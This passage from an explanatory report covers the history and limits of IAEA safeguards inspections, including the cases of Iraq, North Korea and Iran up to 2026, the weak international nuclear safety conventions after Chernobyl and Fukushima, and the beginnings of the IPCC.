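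The planned fuel bank mostly did not come about. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, while the Soviet Union offered 50 and Britain 20. But the United States was also signing supply agreements with dozens of countries, which found it easier to deal with it directly than to go through the agency. Japan made the first purchase through the agency in 1959, buying three tonnes of natural uranium for a research reactor. The agency did not acquire a real reserve until 2019, when it began holding 90 tonnes of reactor fuel material in Kazakhstan for countries whose usual suppliers cut them off.

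This weakened the agency's hand over inspections, because it could demand access in return for fuel only from countries that wanted its fuel.

### Broad rights, narrowly used

The IAEA Statute gave inspectors broad rights from the start, but only where safeguards applied. At first, safeguards covered only projects the agency assisted and cases where states asked for them. Under Article XII, inspectors have "access at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose work involves the safeguarded material. The agency may also examine a plant's design, demand its operating records and require a state to deposit surplus plutonium.

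India led the resistance to safeguards. Homi Bhabha, who ran its atomic program, argued at the 1956 conference that countries that needed help would be subject to controls while countries with bombs would not. He also feared that an agency with power over a country's plutonium would have power over its economy. The Soviet Union supported India. Negotiators compromised by letting states keep the plutonium they needed for research and reactors, under inspection.

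The Board of Governors adopted its first general rules for safeguards in 1961, over Soviet and Indian opposition. The rules covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, a small fraction of what a modern power station produces. The Soviet Union changed its position in 1963, probably because it had come to worry more about new nuclear powers than about American influence in the agency. The Board then extended the rules to large reactors in 1964, rewrote them in 1965, and added plants that extract plutonium in 1966 and fuel factories in 1968.

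Agreements under these rules were item-specific. Inspectors could see the reactor, fuel or equipment that an agreement named, along with any nuclear material produced with it, but they had no right to visit an unlisted reactor next door. A government consented one item at a time, usually because a foreign supplier insisted. Older deals often included no inspections. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s in return for a promise of peaceful use. India took the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, from that reactor, and described the test as peaceful.

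### Comprehensive agreements

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, changed what a state consented to. It recognizes the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a nuclear device before 1967. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities", as NTI, a nuclear security organization, quotes the treaty. That phrase covers natural uranium as well as plutonium and enriched uranium.

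A committee of IAEA members drafted the standard agreement, still known by its document number, INFCIRC/153, in 1970 and 1971. Each government concludes its own version with the agency and is bound by it once it enters into force. Inspectors could now follow nuclear material through a country's whole civil industry, including plants it had built without foreign help.

In exchange, inspectors gave up some of their freedom under Article XII. West Germany and Japan had large nuclear industries and no nuclear weapons, and they worried that inspectors would slow their plants and leak commercial secrets to competitors in countries that faced no inspections. The agreement therefore limits routine inspections to "strategic points", agreed places where inspectors can measure the flow of material. A government can reject individual inspectors, and it usually knows when they are coming.

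The IAEA can request a special inspection outside the places it routinely inspects if it thinks a government has given it too little information. It normally needs that government's agreement. If the government refuses, the IAEA's Board of Governors can declare the access essential and urgent. The government is then legally required to let inspectors in, but it can still physically block them.

### Counting plutonium

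Much routine inspection is bookkeeping. Plant operators keep accounts of their nuclear material, and inspectors check them by counting, weighing and taking samples. At intervals they work out how much material the accounts cannot explain:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

The table gives one year's figures for an imaginary plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.

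| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 120.0 |
| Plus receipts | 800.0 |
| Minus shipments | 790.5 |
| Minus closing stock | 126.5 |
| Material unaccounted for | 3.0 |

Three kilograms is well under the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium. That quantity is 8 kg, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste. For highly enriched uranium, the significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235. The 8 kg threshold is generous, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium and critics have long argued that skilled designers need less.

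A result of 3 kg could occur with no theft or with a theft of 8 kg, because plutonium sticks to pipes and no instrument is exact. If measurement errors over the year come to about 1 percent of the 800 kg received, the result has a standard error of 8 kg. Inspectors who could tolerate one false alarm every twenty years would investigate only results above about 13 kg. If someone took 8 kg, the result would exceed that threshold only about one time in four.

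Missing material is harder to detect at larger plants. At a plant handling 50 kg of plutonium a year, a 1 percent measurement error is half a kilogram, so the loss of 8 kg, one "significant quantity", would be obvious. Japan's plant at Rokkasho has a design capacity of about 8,000 kg a year, where a 1 percent error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at large plants therefore also use cameras, seals and more frequent checks. Ordinary power reactors are much easier to inspect because inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies.

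Even perfect measurement would not reveal a secret plant, because every number in the equation comes from a site that the government has declared. If a government mines its own uranium and enriches it in an undeclared factory, none of that uranium appears in the opening stock, the receipts or any other term, so the declared plants' accounts can balance exactly while the factory makes material for a bomb.

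### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was an early member of the NPT. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited its research center at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found its nuclear material accounts in order. Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, and at other sites, Iraqi engineers were building machines that enriched uranium with large magnets. American engineers had used this method in the Second World War, and most experts thought it was obsolete. The inspectors had never seen those buildings because Iraq had not declared any nuclear material in them.

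In April 1991 the Security Council made it a condition of the ceasefire that IAEA inspectors could go to any site in Iraq, declared or not, and remove or destroy what they found. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program in July, and the IAEA Board formally found it in non-compliance, the first such finding against any state.

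Inspectors dismantled the program over the following years. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, told the Security Council that he had found no evidence that Iraq had revived it. The United States and Britain invaded that month anyway, and American search teams later confirmed that he was right. The inspectors had reached their finding with nearly unlimited access, which Iraq had granted only after losing the 1991 Gulf War.

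In 1992 the Board also confirmed that the agency could use special inspections to look for undeclared material and could draw on information from other governments. It asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Previously, they normally had to report it only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive.

### North Korea refuses a special inspection

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but took more than six years to bring its safeguards agreement into force, although the treaty allowed at most eighteen months. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors took samples and dated them by their radioactive decay products. The ages suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it had declared.

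American satellite photographs showed two places at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that looked like hidden waste stores. Inspectors could have worked out from the waste how much plutonium the plant had actually produced. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of both places. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and in March announced that it would leave the NPT.

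This time the checking worked well, and inspectors used chemical analysis and a little outside intelligence to catch a false declaration within months. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April, but the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider, with China abstaining. When the Board suspended most of its technical assistance in June 1994, North Korea left the agency.

The United States then negotiated a freeze of North Korea's plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze until the deal collapsed and North Korea expelled them in December 2002. It withdrew from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, after which the Council did impose sanctions. Inspectors returned under a later deal, but none have worked there since April 2009.

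The agency's legal right to special inspections is much weaker than it looks, because inspectors are reluctant to use it. The agency has never again requested one that a government openly opposed. It considered one in Syria after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007, but never formally asked.

### The Additional Protocol

Closing other gaps required new legal authority. In May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. A government that does so must describe its uranium mines, its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, every building on its nuclear sites, and its factories for parts such as those for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit many of these places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours when they are already on the site, and can wipe surfaces for traces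 of uranium and plutonium too small to see.

The protocol would have let inspectors enter the other buildings at Tuwaitha, but it gives them far less power than they had in Iraq after 1991. They need a reason for a visit, and the government can cover equipment or restrict their route to protect secrets. Most importantly, the protocol applies only to states that separately accept it, and the NPT does not clearly require them to do so.

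For states with both agreements, the agency can eventually reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country, not just the declared part, is in peaceful use. As of its report on 2025, the agency had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

The agency has also changed its methods without asking for new rights. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how staff now work out each route by which a country could obtain material for a bomb and how long it would take. They give the most attention to routes that would take two years or less. In nearly all the countries where the agency has applied the latest version of this approach, inspectors expected to make no more visits than before.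 Russia objected when the agency developed the approach in the early 2010s, fearing that intelligence from other governments would steer inspectors toward those governments' rivals. The fear isn't absurd, but an agency that refused such intelligence would lose evidence like the photographs of Yongbyon.

### Who gets inspected

At the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan as having no agreement in force at the end of 2024. Guinea and Somalia brought agreements into force in 2026.

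IAEA inspectors carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024, according to the agency. In 2023 they spent over 14,000 days at nuclear sites, Nuclear Engineering International reported. In the mid-2020s the agency spent roughly €160 million a year on this work from its regular budget, or a little over €120,000 per location, plus voluntary contributions.

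Countries with very little nuclear material can have a protocol that suspends most of the usual checks. In mid-2025, thirteen countries still had the oldest version, which excuses them from giving the IAEA even an initial list of their material. The IAEA has stopped drawing any conclusion about these countries. Saudi Arabia gave up this exemption in the year to June 2025.

Countries with nuclear weapons face the lightest inspections, an outcome that fits Bhabha's complaint of 1956. The five that the NPT recognizes have volunteered some civil plants for inspection, and the IAEA selects a few of them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and their agreements still cover only specified items. The IAEA found in 2024 that those items remained in peaceful use, but the finding doesn't cover the arsenals the three countries keep elsewhere. In 2008 a group of supplier countries even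 exempted India from the usual restrictions on nuclear trade.

Defenders reply that inspectors look for civil material being diverted to new weapons programs, so inspecting a country that already makes weapons lawfully from other material would achieve little. Focusing inspections this way is a sensible use of a small budget, but it doesn't make the burden fair. The United States and Britain partly answered the commercial complaint in 1967 by offering to open their civil plants to inspection. The nuclear-weapon states also promised in the NPT to negotiate toward disarmament. After more than fifty years that promise looks unconvincing, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

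Non-nuclear states gain from inspections of their neighbors, whatever the United States or Russia does. Argentina and Brazil, once rivals with secret nuclear programs, began inspecting each other in 1991 and then invited the IAEA in. But the unequal treatment of nuclear and non-nuclear states has made some governments less willing to accept broader inspections. Brazil has resisted the Additional Protocol on the grounds that the nuclear powers should disarm first, and Egypt objects that Israel has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

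### From a finding to the Security Council

The IAEA's Board, which has 35 member states, decides whether inspectors' reports show non-compliance. It decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, and no member has a veto. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to correct it and must also report the case to the Security Council.

The agency's own penalties are mild. It can cut off assistance, recall materials it has supplied and suspend a state's membership rights. Recalling materials would be a serious threat if the bank of nuclear material Eisenhower proposed had become the world's main supplier of reactor fuel, but the agency has supplied little that it could take back.

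The Board has found six countries in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Its decisions have not been consistent. In 2004 it expressed serious concern that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, but it made no finding of non-compliance. South Korea had cooperated once the experiments came to light, and it had powerful allies. Libya also cooperated, giving up a nuclear weapons program that year, but the Board still found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Council, though only for information.

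### Iran from 2002 to 2025

An Iranian exile group revealed in August 2002 that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The old rule on new plants did not yet require Iran to report it. But inspectors who visited in 2003 learned that Iran had imported uranium and run enrichment experiments without telling the agency, both clear breaches.

The Board delayed a finding of non-compliance while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran. Iran suspended enrichment and voluntarily applied an Additional Protocol from December 2003. After Iran restarted part of its uranium work in 2005, the Board found it in non-compliance, and in February 2006 the Board reported it to the Security Council. In response, Iran stopped applying the protocol that same month (IAEA, 2025), and inspectors lost some of their access.

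| Board decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005: finding of non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006: report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2025: second finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| June 2026: regret that Iran had not remedied it | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026: report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Russia and China voted in 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in a deal with six powers, the Council suspended the sanctions, and from January 2016 Iran applied the protocol again. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had reported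 that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran then exceeded them step by step, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the protocol for a second time.

The June 2025 finding concerned older activity at places that Iran had never declared. Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles there, and since 2019 Iran had failed to explain them credibly. The agency concluded that the sites had belonged to a secret program that ran until the early 2000s. It could not tell whether the nuclear material from three of them was still outside safeguards, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The Board passed the resolution on 12 June with 19 votes in favor, as UN News (2025) reported, but postponed the report to the Security Council.

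### After the attacks

Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three of its nuclear sites. Iranian officials have blamed the resolution for giving Israel a pretext, though Israel must have planned an operation of that size long before the vote. The IAEA stopped its inspections at once and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which says a state cannot lawfully do this.

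In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on steps toward resuming inspections. That month the old UN sanctions also returned, through an unusual clause in the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used the clause. Russia and China, which reject the result, could have vetoed a new resolution imposing sanctions but could not veto this automatic return. The clause bypassed the veto only because all five permanent members had accepted it ten years earlier.

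Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November 2025, the day the Board passed another critical resolution. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that by June Iran had 22 declared nuclear facilities, 13 of them undamaged by the 2025 strikes, and that inspectors had entered only those at the Bushehr power station in the latest reporting period. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when the first attacks began. At 60 percent, that stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency had verified nearly all of the stock before those first attacks, but since then it has been unable to say where any of it is.

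In June 2026, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said inspections would go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). They had not done so by the time the Board met in September. The four Western governments that had drafted the next resolution said Iran had allowed no access to any nuclear facility in the latest reporting period.

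They also argued, in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that the Board had a mandatory duty to report non-compliance and had put it off at meeting after meeting for more than a year. The Statute's wording supports them, since it says that the Board "shall report" non-compliance. But the Board had also waited more than four months in 2005 and 2006, and it treats the timing as a political choice. Russia, China and Iran called the referral legally baseless. The Board approved it on 9 September, with Russia, China and Niger opposed, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

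At the Security Council's meeting on 27 October, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access. Observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because of the Russian and Chinese vetoes (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). The Board had followed the same procedure as in 2006, with almost as many votes. The main difference was that two permanent members of the Council had changed sides. Iran was also already under the restored sanctions.

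Iran blames the attacks for its supposed non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks can't explain the 2025 finding, which came a day before the first bombs and concerned years of unanswered questions. They are a stronger defense of what Iran has done since. The IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and few governments would readily show inspectors where their uranium is while another country threatens to bomb it. But the danger of unexploded bombs or collapsed tunnels does not explain why Iran closed sites that had not been attacked.

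In November 2026 Iran told the agency that it would not discuss monitoring under the threat of attack, but promised to resume full safeguards when conditions allowed. The agency suggested gradual steps. It was also increasingly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, whose exact location it still does not know. Inspectors had been due to visit the plant for the first time on the day the 2025 war began (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). At the Board's meeting on 19 November the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that they were blaming the victim, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The only inspections of the previous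 quarter had been at Bushehr, where the working reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, far below the level needed for a bomb.

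## IAEA nuclear safety and why Chernobyl brought few binding standards

IAEA inspectors who enter a power station to count its fuel have no authority over how safely the station runs. The agency also writes nuclear safety standards, but most governments are free to ignore them. The 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive material over much of Europe and led to three new treaties, none of which made the standards binding.

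### Rules in return for help

Under its Statute, the IAEA can apply its safety standards to its own operations and to projects that use materials, equipment or information it has supplied. It can apply them elsewhere only if states ask. A country that gets the agency's help with a reactor must sign an agreement to follow the standards on that project, according to ElBaradei, Nwogugu and Rames in *International law and nuclear energy* (1995). Safeguards also began as a condition of the agency's help, but the NPT later extended them to whole countries. No treaty has extended the safety standards in this way, and the agency has helped to build few reactors.

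The agency issued its first codes for power plants in 1978, covering regulation, siting, design, operation and quality assurance. In 1983 it surveyed 30 countries that had or planned nuclear power. Nine had endorsed the codes or made them a legal requirement, and three of those nine had no working power plant. Another 19 used the codes only for reference or training.

Since 1982 the agency has also offered safety reviews, in which experienced staff from other plants spend about three weeks at a power station. The host government must invite the team, and it chooses the reactor and receives a confidential report. By September 1991 the teams had visited 61 of the world's 412 power reactors, according to *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors. Safety and radiation protection received about 6 percent of the agency's regular budget in 1991.

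### Two treaties in five months

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were testing a generator when the reactor's power surged and explosions tore it open. The Soviet Union did not officially notify the IAEA for two days. The agency had published guidelines on reporting such accidents the year before, but they were not binding and the Soviet Union did not follow them. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* describes how, about four days after the accident, Soviet citizens on the IAEA's staff unofficially approached American colleagues because they wanted to buy plastic film to spray on the contaminated ground. The Americans gave them the name of a company.

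Between 1981 and 1984 the United States tried and failed to interest other governments in a treaty on emergency assistance. After Chernobyl, about 160 government experts drafted two treaties in less than four weeks. The IAEA's members adopted both at a special session that ended on 26 September, five months after the accident. The first, the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), took effect a month later because it needed the consent of only three states. The second, on assistance after an accident, took effect in February 1987. The drafters worked quickly because they started from the agency's guidelines and because neither treaty affected how anyone ran a reactor.

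The notification convention requires a government to promptly tell the IAEA and any country at risk when and where an accident happened, and then to describe its likely cause and the material released. But this duty applies only if the release could be of "radiological safety significance" to another state, and the government that had the accident is the first to judge whether it could. France and Italy feared that this would allow the same delay as at Chernobyl. The State Department replied that a numerical threshold would require almost instant calculations from poor data. Both points seem right, and the WHO's 24-hour reporting deadline has a similar weakness.

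The assistance convention asks states to tell the agency which experts and equipment they could offer. It does not oblige them to send any.

### Eight years for the third

Austria, Finland and West Germany wanted mandatory safety standards enforced by inspections, and Austria and West Germany suggested safeguards as one possible model. The United States was among the countries that resisted. It argued that such a system would infringe national sovereignty, be expensive and push everyone toward the "lowest common denominator". Governments tend to agree on weak rules when all of them must consent, but a minimum standard would not have stopped any country from doing better. The last objection was therefore more a reason to expect little benefit from binding standards than to expect harm.

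By 1991 the main worry was about 40 older Soviet-designed reactors in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. Many lacked basic features such as emergency cooling or a structure to contain a radioactive release. Unless they exempted the most dangerous reactors, binding standards would have closed some of them and required expensive repairs to others, in countries already in economic crisis. GAO nevertheless urged the State Department to reconsider its opposition to mandatory standards.

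Experts met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994 to draft the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which a conference in Vienna adopted on 17 June 1994. It took effect in October 1996. The drafters chose general principles over technical standards partly to attract the countries with Soviet-designed reactors, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1993).

The preamble to the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) calls it an "incentive Convention". The convention covers only civil power plants on land. Each party must have safety laws, a licensing system, tested emergency plans and a regulator that is separate from anyone promoting nuclear power. These duties are legally binding but leave most of the detail to each government.

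Under Article 6, which covers existing plants, a government must urgently make "all reasonably practicable improvements" and should plan to shut down any plant it cannot upgrade. However, the timing of a shutdown may take account of "the whole energy context" and the economic impact, so a poor country that relies on an unsafe reactor has a legal argument for keeping it running.

The convention gives no one the right to inspect plants and sets no penalties. If parties disagree about what it requires, they must consult one another at a meeting. A party can leave on one year's notice.

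### Reports, questions and answers

The parties check one another through peer review, in which each government reports on its own conduct and the others question it. For the latest round, reports were due by 1 September 2025, written questions by 15 December and answers by 16 March 2026. Delegates then met in Vienna for two weeks in April. They split into seven groups, each including countries with large nuclear programs, small programs and none. Each group discussed its members' reports and agreed by consensus on a review of every member country, including the challenges it faced. The debates are confidential, but the parties publish a summary. Governments can object to having their national reports posted online, but most reports are eventually posted.

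The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026) shows that governments asked 5,481 written questions and left only 79 unanswered. Of the 98 parties, 11 did not attend and 13 filed no report. None of those 13 countries has a nuclear power plant, though the summary treats incomplete participation as a recurring problem. Bangladesh's failure to answer its written questions is more worrying, because it was building its first plant. Iran, which has a working reactor at Bushehr, is not a party.

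ICAO sends auditors to its members and publishes scores, whereas this review depends largely on what governments write about themselves. The review also has no way to settle a serious dispute. Russian forces occupy Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power station, and Russia tried to report on it as a Russian plant. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) asked the parties to reject this because the IAEA regards the plant as Ukrainian. The published summary notes only that some parties disagreed about the reporting.

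### Fukushima and the Swiss amendment

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and more than 160,000 people fled. Japan was a party to the convention and had been through four review meetings. Yet its nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which seems to conflict with the convention's rule on separating regulation from promotion. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy specialist at Harvard, told The Moscow Times (2011) that the IAEA and others had reviewed the site several times, but that its emergency plan turned out to be "completely inadequate".

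Russia called that spring for binding IAEA standards, a call that a Greenpeace campaigner dismissed as public relations. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a narrower change, an amendment to the convention requiring new plants to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land for years. Under the text in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), the same objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants".

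In spring 2014, two thirds of the voting parties agreed to hold a conference on the amendment. By the time the conference met on 9 February 2015, Russia and the United States both opposed the amendment, according to Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*. The parties had agreed to proceed by consensus, so the opponents could block the change.

The convention allowed a vote, but winning one would have achieved little because an amendment needs ratification by three quarters of the parties, or 58 of the 77 at the time, and then binds only those that ratify it. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, thought that forcing a vote would be counterproductive because the United States, China and India could have stayed out (ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*). Rafael Grossi, who chaired the conference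 as Argentina's ambassador and now runs the IAEA, warned against a "two speed" system.

The parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is not legally binding. It contains the Swiss aims for new plants and adds that these plants should avoid early or very large radioactive releases. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements "in a timely manner". Wanner called the result a success and noted that parts of the declaration were more specific than the Swiss amendment.

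For old reactors, though, the declaration is arguably weaker than the convention, which already required reasonably practicable improvements "as a matter of urgency". In practice, the declaration mainly affected peer review, because governments agreed to report on how they were applying the new principles. *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov, head of the Russian delegation* (2015) welcomed the outcome for preserving the convention's "integrity".

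### What the EU did differently

The European Union had written similar aims into binding law in July 2014, seven months before the Vienna conference. Its directive required regulators to show how old reactors could be upgraded to limit the effects of accidents, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. The directive requires only reasonably practicable improvements at existing plants, so its requirements are not much tougher than those of the Vienna Declaration. But if an EU government fails to carry it out, the European Commission can take the government to the EU's court, which can eventually impose fines.

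EU members were used to this because safety standards from Euratom, the European nuclear community that most of them had belonged to for decades, were already mandatory. The EU could also put pressure on countries that wanted to join. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia agreed as part of their accession terms to close eight old Soviet-designed reactors, including two in Lithuania of the same basic type as the one at Chernobyl. The last of the eight shut down at the end of 2009.

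### Why governments refused

Governments that opposed binding safety standards usually cited sovereignty, since a foreign body that can close a reactor has a say in a country's electricity supply. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of them already let IAEA inspectors into the same power stations to check that nuclear material wasn't being diverted to weapons. But the IAEA inspects few civil plants in the United States, Russia and China, and binding safety standards would have applied to all of their power reactors, so for these countries the loss of sovereignty would have been largely new.

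Cost fits the pattern of support better. Wanner expected votes for the Swiss amendment to come from countries with no nuclear plants and from countries, such as France, whose laws already required much the same. The amendment would have cost both groups little. In 2015, more than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old. Bloomberg cited some industry estimates that put French spending on safety upgrades at about four times the American level. A European-style standard would therefore have cost American utilities more, though US officials presented the problem as avoiding division.

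Governments also tend to see an accident as a national failure, while a secret weapons program is a threat to other countries. No government wants a meltdown, and the country that has one usually suffers most. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union permanently resettled more than 116,000 people. A government that diverts plutonium does so deliberately and expects to gain, so its neighbors have a stronger reason to insist on inspectors. But this reasoning underestimates harm abroad. Austria paid its farmers nearly $70 million for losses from Chernobyl, and West Germany paid more than $100 million.

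Another reason is that other countries have little they can refuse a state that regulates its power stations badly, whereas they can deny a badly regulated airline permission to land. The IAEA's rules for transporting radioactive material support this explanation. The agency first published them in 1961 as recommendations, and international transport bodies later made them binding by adopting them by reference, as ElBaradei and colleagues describe. Transport is the part of nuclear safety where the hazard routinely crosses borders and other governments can turn a shipment away.

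### The case for peer review

Defenders of the convention argue that engineers speak more openly about their plants' faults when nobody can punish them for it. American practice offers some support for this. In 1991 the US regulator published reports of incidents at US plants but kept foreign ones secret because it feared that other countries would otherwise stop sharing them. Peer review has also kept the United States, Russia, China and India in one system, which a stricter treaty might not have done. A general duty to improve can also keep up with new knowledge without the amendments that a detailed technical rule would need.

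There is little direct evidence. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010) found that most member countries thought the convention strengthened safety worldwide, but those governments had designed the process and were reviewing one another. After the Fukushima meltdowns a year later, many countries reassessed their reactors and made improvements, but national regulators started much of that work without waiting for a review meeting. Severe accidents are also too rare to show whether plants under the EU's binding rules are safer than those elsewhere.

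A better test would be whether governments fix the problems that their peers point out. In April 2026 the groups identified 164 challenges and made 57 suggestions. Governments are supposed to say in their next reports how they have responded, and the parties will discuss those reports in April 2029, again in private.

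## The IPCC, an advisory panel whose methods became compulsory

A government that joins the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, must count its emissions using the IPCC's methods, although the IPCC cannot order it to cut them. The choice of method can affect whether the government appears to have met its targets. The IAEA's safety standards never gained comparable force, even though the IAEA, unlike the IPCC, has a founding treaty.

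### Why six experts were not enough

In 1985 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and an international council of scientific unions organized a meeting of scientists in Villach, Austria. The scientists, who attended as individuals and came mostly from rich countries, concluded that the first half of the twenty-first century could bring a greater rise in global temperature than any in human history. In July 1986 the three organizations set up an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, and each nominated two experts to it.

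*Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) describes the group's defects. The group had no money, no defined set of questions, and no obligation to report to any government or even to its sponsors' governing bodies. Workshops held in its name in 1987 proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala, who had worked for the IPCC, objects that such a limit depends on how much harm a society will tolerate, which scientists have no special qualification to judge.

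Mostafa Tolba, who ran UNEP, wanted a climate treaty immediately. Governments had just signed a convention on the ozone layer, and he wrote to George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, urging his country to act on climate too. American agencies disagreed on how to reply. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty but first wanted an assessment involving governments to resolve the scientific disputes. The Department of Energy dismissed the Villach report because it was "not prepared by government officials". The White House thought the evidence was inconclusive and action would be expensive.

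The agencies compromised by proposing an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. This gave the Department of Energy its official experts, let the White House put off a decision, and kept a treaty possible. The WMO's executive council adopted the idea in mid-1987. Agrawala points out that this was a year before the June 1988 Toronto conference, which some accounts credit with the panel's creation.

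Governments did not go straight to a climate treaty, although Agrawala thinks the evidence on climate in 1985 was at least as strong as the evidence on ozone when they signed the ozone convention. No coalition of governments was ready to rebuild its energy supply, and many governments did not trust the experts. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the IPCC's first chair, told a skeptical colleague that many countries "simply don't trust assessments in which their scientists and policymakers have not participated". *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in a book edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, recounts the conversation and also suggests that the United States wanted more control over any decision to act.

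### The panel's first mandate

The IPCC first met in November 1988. On 6 December the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 43/53 without a vote. Keating (2026), in a *Q&A* for the climate news site Carbon Brief, credits this resolution with establishing the panel, but in the text the Assembly only "endorses" what the WMO and UNEP had already done. The Assembly also gave the panel more work. In the UN General Assembly's *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988), it asked for a review, with recommendations, of five subjects:

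1. the science of climate change
2. its social and economic impact
3. possible responses
4. existing treaties that bear on climate
5. elements for a possible climate convention

The last two items made the IPCC partly a place to prepare a treaty. They went to a working group that the United States chaired, and American officials reportedly used the position to argue that their existing policies were working and that further action was not urgent.

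The panel finished its first report in 1990. That December the General Assembly gave the treaty negotiations to a separate committee, so the IPCC lost part of its mandate after two years. The loss probably helped the panel, because its scientists no longer shared an organization with treaty negotiators. The committee completed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992. The committee's founding chairman, Jean Ripert, told Agrawala that the IPCC had educated many government officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate.

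### One assessment, from outline to approval

The IPCC now has 195 member governments and a small secretariat in Geneva. Its three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways of reducing emissions. In every assessment cycle, each group produces a report, and the IPCC then publishes a shorter synthesis.

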